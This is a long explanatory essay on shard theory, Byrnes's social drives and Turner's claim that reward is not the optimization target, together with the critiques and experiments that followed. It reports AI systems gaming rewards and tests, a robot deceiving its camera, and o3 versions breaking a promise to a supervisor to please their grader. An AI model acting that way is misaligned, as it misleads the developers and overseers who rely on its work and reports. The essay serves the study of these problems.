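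Turner accused tailcalled of reasoning by analogy. He argued that some people's indifference to weaker creatures is weak evidence about AI unless we know what causes it. Tailcalled then suggested a cause. A healthy, strong person may one day fall ill, so it makes sense for them to support rules under which everyone counts equally, and these rules may later protect people who never had any power. An AI that never expected to be weak would have no such reason to support these rules.

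Insurance against illness doesn't explain why parents love a baby. Their love shows that a mind can care about someone far weaker than itself. But if inborn parental instincts produce that love, an AI without those instincts might learn from the same experiences and never come to feel it.

### Ten bits of selection

Pope also wanted to learn from unusually kind people. He thought the underlying causes of caring, which he and Turner call generators, could produce much more of it, because picking the most caring of 1,000 people takes only 10 bits of selection. He noted that machines can lift a ton using the same aerodynamics as birds, though no bird can lift that much.

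If caring is a single trait with a normal distribution, the highest of 1,000 people will be, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Picking that person takes about 10 bits of selection. Another 10 bits, enough to pick the highest of a million, add about 1.6 standard deviations, and 10 more, enough for a billion, add little more than 1.

Height illustrates this. If men average 175 centimeters with a standard deviation of 7, the tallest of 1,000 will be about 198 centimeters and the tallest of a million about 209. These figures describe how much men vary, but we can't infer from them whether a man could be four meters tall, or whether his heart and bones would cope at that height.

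The same is true of caring, because a trait can vary widely below a ceiling. Exam scores may range from 20 to 100, but nobody can score 110. Standard deviations also measure differences between humans, and nobody knows how many would make a superintelligence safe. The most caring person in 1,000 has shown that care only in ordinary human circumstances, and may simply be good at appearing caring. Pope's plan was to understand the generators well enough to strengthen them, if that is possible.

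### Greater power and inborn drives

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong doubted that human values would survive a large increase in human power. He argued that people's values look stable because people are limited. If people could change themselves at will and become far more intelligent, he thought, other parts of them would be stable, probably not including much of what they value now.

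Turner asked Armstrong to imagine pills that would each give Turner a different set of values. If Turner understood what each pill did, would he choose one that made him want almost nothing he wants now? Armstrong agreed that he had approached the question from the wrong angle, and he offered another example. An AI runs a company and gets its reward from the stock price. While it is weak, it can raise the price only by making the company more valuable. Once it is powerful enough, it takes over the ticker that displays the price. Its reward function hasn't changed, but it can now raise the displayed price without making the company more valuable. Armstrong thought contraception had similarly separated the human wish for sex from the wish for children.

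The pill example doesn't address this version, because the AI never faces a choice between old values and new ones. Turner comes closer in his reply to another reader, who expected an AI to tamper with any reward meant to make it kind, as people alter their feelings with drugs. Turner replied that this misunderstands what reward does. In his view, reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, and the AI need not come to want the reward itself. On this view, Armstrong's AI would seize the ticker only if it had learned to care about the ticker rather than the company. Turner's reply doesn't show how to ensure that it learns to care about the company.

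The commenter Archimedes thought that human kindness depends on specific inborn drives. Another reader considered relying on empathy hopelessly naive, because empathy evolved by helping animals survive and an AI will face no such pressure. Turner replied that airplanes fly without having evolved, a comparison similar to Pope's with the Wright brothers. Evolution may explain why people have empathy, but Turner wanted to know how a brain produces it. His reply answers the objection about evolutionary pressure well, but Archimedes could accept it and still say that an AI needs the inborn drives to be kind.

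Byrnes has done the most to work out what those drives might be, and Turner and Pope took much of their view of the brain from him. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex, and a part that genes specify, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part supplies the rewards. Asterisk agrees with this division and expects some of the most useful lessons for alignment to come from studying how the genetically specified part trains the rest.

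Byrnes proposes that a single inborn circuit, which he has not confirmed in the brain, accounts for much of human social life. *Social drives 1* (2025) describes two of its effects on how we feel about people we like. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when a friend thinks well of us. The circuit works in reverse toward enemies, so their suffering feels good. Sympathy can also lead people to look away from someone in pain, because looking away stops the unpleasant feeling, as helping would.

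In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes argues that Approval Reward also distorts how people think about AI. It makes using others callously seem like a strange exception, so people expect any intelligent mind to see it that way.

Byrnes returned to the subject in July 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, and asked what would happen if engineers gave a powerful AI Sympathy and Approval Reward. He thinks an AI with sympathy alone might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips to make them feel good. In people, Approval Reward works against such plans by making them proud to be honest and to respect what others want.

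This brings Byrnes back to tailcalled's worry about power. When he feels tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught, which a superintelligence might have no reason to fear. But he also notices that he dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and that he will readily annoy people by disagreeing with them if he is sure he is right. He concludes that this kind of pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if it develops in a certain way.

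Honesty can develop from the wish to impress particular people. Byrnes distrusts this route for AI, because an AI can learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. He prefers to start from a dislike of being confused, which he believes is what first made him scrupulous about the truth.

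## What the authors and others did with the idea

Byrnes works on the inborn part of the explanation the essay asked for. Pope and Turner worked on the learned part and published their attempt, which they named shard theory, in September 2022.

### Shard theory

A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in certain situations. Pope and Turner's example is a baby with a pouch of juice. The baby grabs the pouch and tastes sweet juice. The taste triggers inborn reward circuitry, which strengthens the brain activity that came just before, so the baby is more likely to grab the next pouch it sees. Later the baby crawls to a pouch that is out of reach, and the reward strengthens crawling toward juice as well. Once the baby has a rough model of its surroundings, thinking about where the juice might be also leads to reward. The juice shard is the resulting set of habits and thoughts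 that steers the baby toward juice whenever juice seems available.

Several shards may be active at once, and Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for plans. The juice shard, for example, bids for plans that should lead to juice. One reader saw a close match with research on the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Separate regions of its brain bid for fleeing, mating or tracking prey, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest bid through. This research makes the bidding more plausible, but the lamprey's options may be largely inborn, so it is weaker evidence that learning creates shards.

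In CHAI's example of the smiling friend, a friendship shard forms and is active when the friend is nearby. Turner similarly explains that people care more about those they can see because most of the thoughts that built up their caring occurred around other people. Such explanations are easy to make up after the fact, and Pope granted on AXRP that most of the theory's successes concern things people already knew. He thought observations could still contradict the theory. For example, shard theory could not explain people being anxious around tall sunflowers, because no inborn reward circuitry responds to sunflowers.

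In *Shard Theory: is it true for humans?* (2024), ErisApprentice compared the theory with research on learning and found that it describes conditioning fairly well. In a 2016 experiment, people searched for circles of a certain color, and finding some colors earned them money. Those colors later caught their attention at once, especially in people who released more dopamine. But people can also direct their attention according to their goals, as when they make themselves listen to a lecture, and ErisApprentice thinks shard theory neglects this. Someone who reaches for juice without thinking may stop when they remember that it belongs to a coworker. People also get most of the ideas behind their long-term plans from what others say and do, not from their own rewards.

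A shard theorist could answer that the wish not to upset a coworker is one more shard, competing with the shard that values juice. But neither that answer nor the juice example explains how people come to value something they have only heard about.

### A plan for training an AI to value diamonds

In October 2022 Turner applied the theory to the diamond problem. In his plan, the developers first make sure that the AI has learned a concept of diamond. Then they put it in many different situations and press a reward button when it goes for diamonds. This is meant to give thoughts about diamonds more influence over the AI's decisions, so that a diamond shard forms. The plan doesn't require anyone to define diamond or to find diamonds in the AI's model of the world.

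Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, thought the plan would produce either an AI without general intelligence or one with the wrong goals. He argued that training only on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers toward diamonds. To make it intelligent, the developers would have to add tasks that require thinking, and the rewards for those tasks would strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the diamond training might teach the AI to value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds.

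Soares expected the main trouble to come when the AI reflects on its own shards. He gave the example of people who can't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one but can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this in themselves might decide to care about people who are out of sight, or might decide that caring about those in front of them was a mistake. Soares also mentioned people who love to mock their opponents and feel slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger than the unease, but we can't infer from that which will survive reflection. He found nothing in Turner's plan to show that an AI would settle on valuing diamonds. The researcher John Wentworth raised a related objection that Turner gave no reason why the AI wouldn't learn unintended ways to earn the reward.

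The two sides also wanted different things from a solution. MIRI had posed the problem to learn how to aim a mind reliably at one target, and Soares thought an AI that made some diamonds while pursuing much else would teach researchers little about that. Turner thinks an imperfect mixture of shards may be good enough, because human welfare counts for more in an AI's decisions when its good shards are stronger. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about extra goals but not to the argument about reflection, since even a strong shard might not survive reflection.

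### Why nobody copied a human childhood

In his June 2023 interview, Pope gave a weak and a strong reason for studying how human values form. The weak reason, which applies to almost any approach to alignment, is that anyone who wants an AI to respect human values should know what they are, where they come from and how they might change. The strong reason is his argument from the copied painting for reproducing the process behind human values.

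Filan remarked that the projects of Pope and his colleagues looked nothing like an attempt to have AIs learn values the way people do. Pope agreed, saying that companies' training methods already closely resembled human learning and that the remaining differences either mattered little or would shrink as models grew. He added that researchers outside the companies couldn't afford to experiment with training at anywhere near the scale of a brain.

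Pope even thought some features of the brain would be dangerous in an AI. A person can adopt an entirely new moral view just by thinking about moral philosophy, and give no outward sign of it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, changed its parameters only when its developers trained it, on inputs and outputs they could inspect, and Pope preferred this.

His own project was a tool for finding how a round of training had changed a model. It would compare many conversations from before and after the training and sort them into clusters. If 80 percent of the conversations in a cluster about liking geese came from the newly trained model, the developers would learn that the training had made it fonder of geese, a change they might not have thought to check for.

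Pope's answer weakens his strong reason. Copying the brain closely is supposed to be safer because nobody knows which features matter, yet Pope was confident that most of the remaining differences between brains and AI systems did not matter. Byrnes, who thinks language models learn mainly by imitation, would not accept that AI systems are already close to brains. The weak reason still holds, and a tool that looks for unexpected changes suits it well.

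### From theory to experiments

Turner stopped working mainly on theory at the end of 2022 because AI was advancing quickly, he wanted to make a concrete difference, and he was tired of arguing on LessWrong. The researcher Andrew Critch had also persuaded him that arguments on the internet achieve little. As Turner remembers it, Critch advised him to do something other people didn't know how to do, and to mention shard theory when they asked how he did it.

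Turner and his collaborators began with a small neural network that moves a mouse through a maze to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to that corner. They expected to find several goals inside the network, each active in certain situations, and they did. They measured the difference between the network's internal activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. When they subtracted this difference from the network's activity as it ran, the mouse largely ignored the cheese. They could also draw the mouse toward a chosen spot by changing a single number inside the network.

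They then did something similar with a language model, GPT-2-XL. When they added the difference between its activity for "Love" and for "Hate", its writing became more positive. Turner called the technique activation engineering, and dozens of papers built on it in 2023 and 2024. But after Turner joined Google DeepMind, he and a colleague failed to raise the benchmark scores of the company's Gemini model with it.

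The maze result is the best evidence here that reward-based training can give an artificial network several goals at once that depend on the situation. But it comes from one small network and isn't evidence about whether human values form this way. Activation engineering works whether or not shard theory is true.

Turner still considered shard theory broadly correct in October 2024, but he thought he and Pope had never reached its interesting parts. He had underestimated the work of explaining the basic ideas and burned out before getting past them. Some readers told him that everyone already knew these ideas, but he thought those readers hadn't understood them. One critical reviewer found that most of the theory's true claims had appeared elsewhere, especially in work on predictive processing, and that its new terms made that work harder to find. Turner wished he had set out his claims one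 by one, so that others could criticize them more easily, and had called shard theory a frame instead of a theory. He also found it harder to say what a chatbot's shards would be than a person's or a maze-solving network's.

### "Reward is not the optimization target"

Researchers have pursued one part of this work for longer because they can test it on today's models. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that an AI trained with reward will probably not make reward its main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, if the task were eating pizza, such an agent would choose the reward signal without the pizza over the pizza without the signal.

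Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The robot is processing information about trash and cans at the time, so the reward strengthens its tendencies to notice trash, pick it up and put it away. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because nothing has ever strengthened thoughts about the button. The robot also has a reason not to seize it, because doing so would turn the robot into something that no longer cares about trash.

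Turner considers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He replies that it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red things. Training doesn't by itself determine which kind will result.

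Turner's evidence included people's usual reluctance to wirehead, but he conceded that some people do value reward strongly. He guessed that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. He didn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal, so it is unclear how much this weakens his argument.

In 2023 he added that the essay is about methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly, without having it plan with a model of the world. He had thought the main lessons would apply more widely. The narrower claim doesn't cover the planning agents that worry Byrnes.

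### How the claim has fared

By 2025 language models were often reward hacking, which usually means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. For example, a model might write code that only returns the answers the tests expect. Many people asked Turner whether this refuted him. He replied that a model that cheats on a test is exploiting a badly specified task, which is different from wanting the reward signal for its own sake. He pointed to an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gradually led the model Claude toward rewriting its own reward function. By his count, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

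Turner stands by his claims that reward is not by definition a trained agent's goal and that a reward function doesn't usually express a goal. He is less sure of his forecast that trained systems won't primarily pursue reward, and he has withdrawn one argument for it. He had reasoned that an AI would learn to care about other things before it knew what reward was, as people value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. This comparison with people fails for language models, because they have read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before their reward-based training begins. The training can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward.

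Turner also proposed an experiment to test whether good results are enough to train good habits. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with tests, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a special case for the wrong one. With instructions that encouraged this, it cheated 28 percent of the time. The researchers kept only the 146 honest solutions and trained the model on them with the encouragement removed. It then cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. Similar training with the instructions left in made it cheat less.

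The honest solutions came with the model's written reasoning. In 32 percent of cases the model wrote that it intended to pass the tests, and in 20 percent it noted that a test was wrong. Turner concluded that training had strengthened the thinking that led to an answer as well as the answer itself, an effect he had argued for since 2022. The result depended on how much a model cheated before training. GPT-4o also cheated more afterward, while GPT-4.1, which had already cheated a great deal, cheated less. But every model cheated more after this training than after ordinary training on the same solutions.

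The result supports Turner's view that training shapes how a model thinks. It is weaker evidence about reward, because the researchers had the model imitate selected answers and gave it no reward. A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* pointed out that training on written reasoning will produce more such reasoning, whereas Turner's claim was about the computations inside the network. Another commenter objected that researchers had already widely discussed, before 2022, models that get high reward for the wrong reasons.

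*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a practical use of the finding. Researchers reverse the procedure by training a model on its answers while adding an instruction to cheat. After this training, GPT-4.1-mini exploited flaws in its task less than before, whereas ordinary training on its highest-scoring answers made it exploit them more.

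The strongest evidence against Turner's forecast comes from a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, wanted to know whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. (The grader is the automated process that scores its work.) Usually these coincide, so the researchers made them conflict. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Then they measured

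gap = R(grader wants f, leadership wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, leadership wants f)

where f is a behavior and R is how often the model shows it. A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then can't finish its coding task without it. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The late version often stated its choice explicitly in its written reasoning.

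The same pattern appeared in harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the gaps changed comparatively little. The researchers also examined two models that others had trained until the models cheated on tests. On short coding tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

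To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and tried to identify each model from the gaps. This mostly worked, though the model trained to please the user still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The tasks were mostly short, the trend over training comes from a single run, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways.

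These results count against Turner's expectation that reward would play only a secondary part in what a trained AI pursues, but they don't show that o3 was a reward optimizer in his sense. In the promise test the grader rewards finishing the task, so the model chooses between the grader's approval and its developers' wishes, never between reward and the task. The method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for itself from one that seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

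Turner has said what would prove him wrong. An AI would have to choose reward over finishing the task more than 70 percent of the time, in varied settings, after ordinary training. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by altering stored scores or deceiving whatever assigns them. This last condition makes the test stricter than his 2022 definition, which doesn't mention tampering. A model that would break a promise to please its grader but never tampers with the reward signal would not disprove his prediction, though its developers still could not trust it.

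### Evidence from human societies

All this work is about what happens inside one learner. A reader of the shard theory posts doubted that this was the right focus, because cooperative shards may grow only under feedback from a society that the learner can't ignore, and a very powerful AI could ignore society. Turner replied that other people's approval or anger shapes someone only by causing reward events in that person's brain, and that developers can supply an AI with such events directly. The reader was not satisfied, because a learner can also earn approval by deception. In one well-known case, a robot hand learned to appear to grasp an object by placing itself in front of the camera.

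*Alignment is social*, a talk at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes the reader's side of this dispute further. According to its abstract, societies get self-interested people to treat others well without giving them all the same preferences. They use informal customs and formal institutions to decide which behavior is acceptable, and then bring people's behavior into line. The speaker proposes three ways to apply this to AI: building agents that can recognize and follow a community's norms, training models to justify their actions in ways that hold up in debate, and letting juries of citizens oversee how models behave.

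This approach is meant to explain why strangers who care little about one another can usually live together safely, whereas Turner wants to know why a person cares about a friend. If norms and institutions explain much of people's good behavior, that behavior is weaker evidence about their values than Turner's argument requires. The two accounts can be combined, since a child who learns to follow norms may come to care about them. But an AI that follows norms without caring about them is safe only as long as someone can enforce them.

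In a paper published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, Voudouris and colleagues also observe that norms and institutions make it reasonably safe to delegate work to people, and that AI agents lack these constraints. They want to use the human sciences mainly to improve how people supervise AI. People choose the training data, rate the answers and check the finished systems, so their mistakes can affect what an AI learns. The researchers propose studying five weaknesses in human supervisors: their judgments are biased and depend on context, their values conflict, their attention is limited, they are poor at imagining what would have happened otherwise, and they can't verify work beyond their own expertise.
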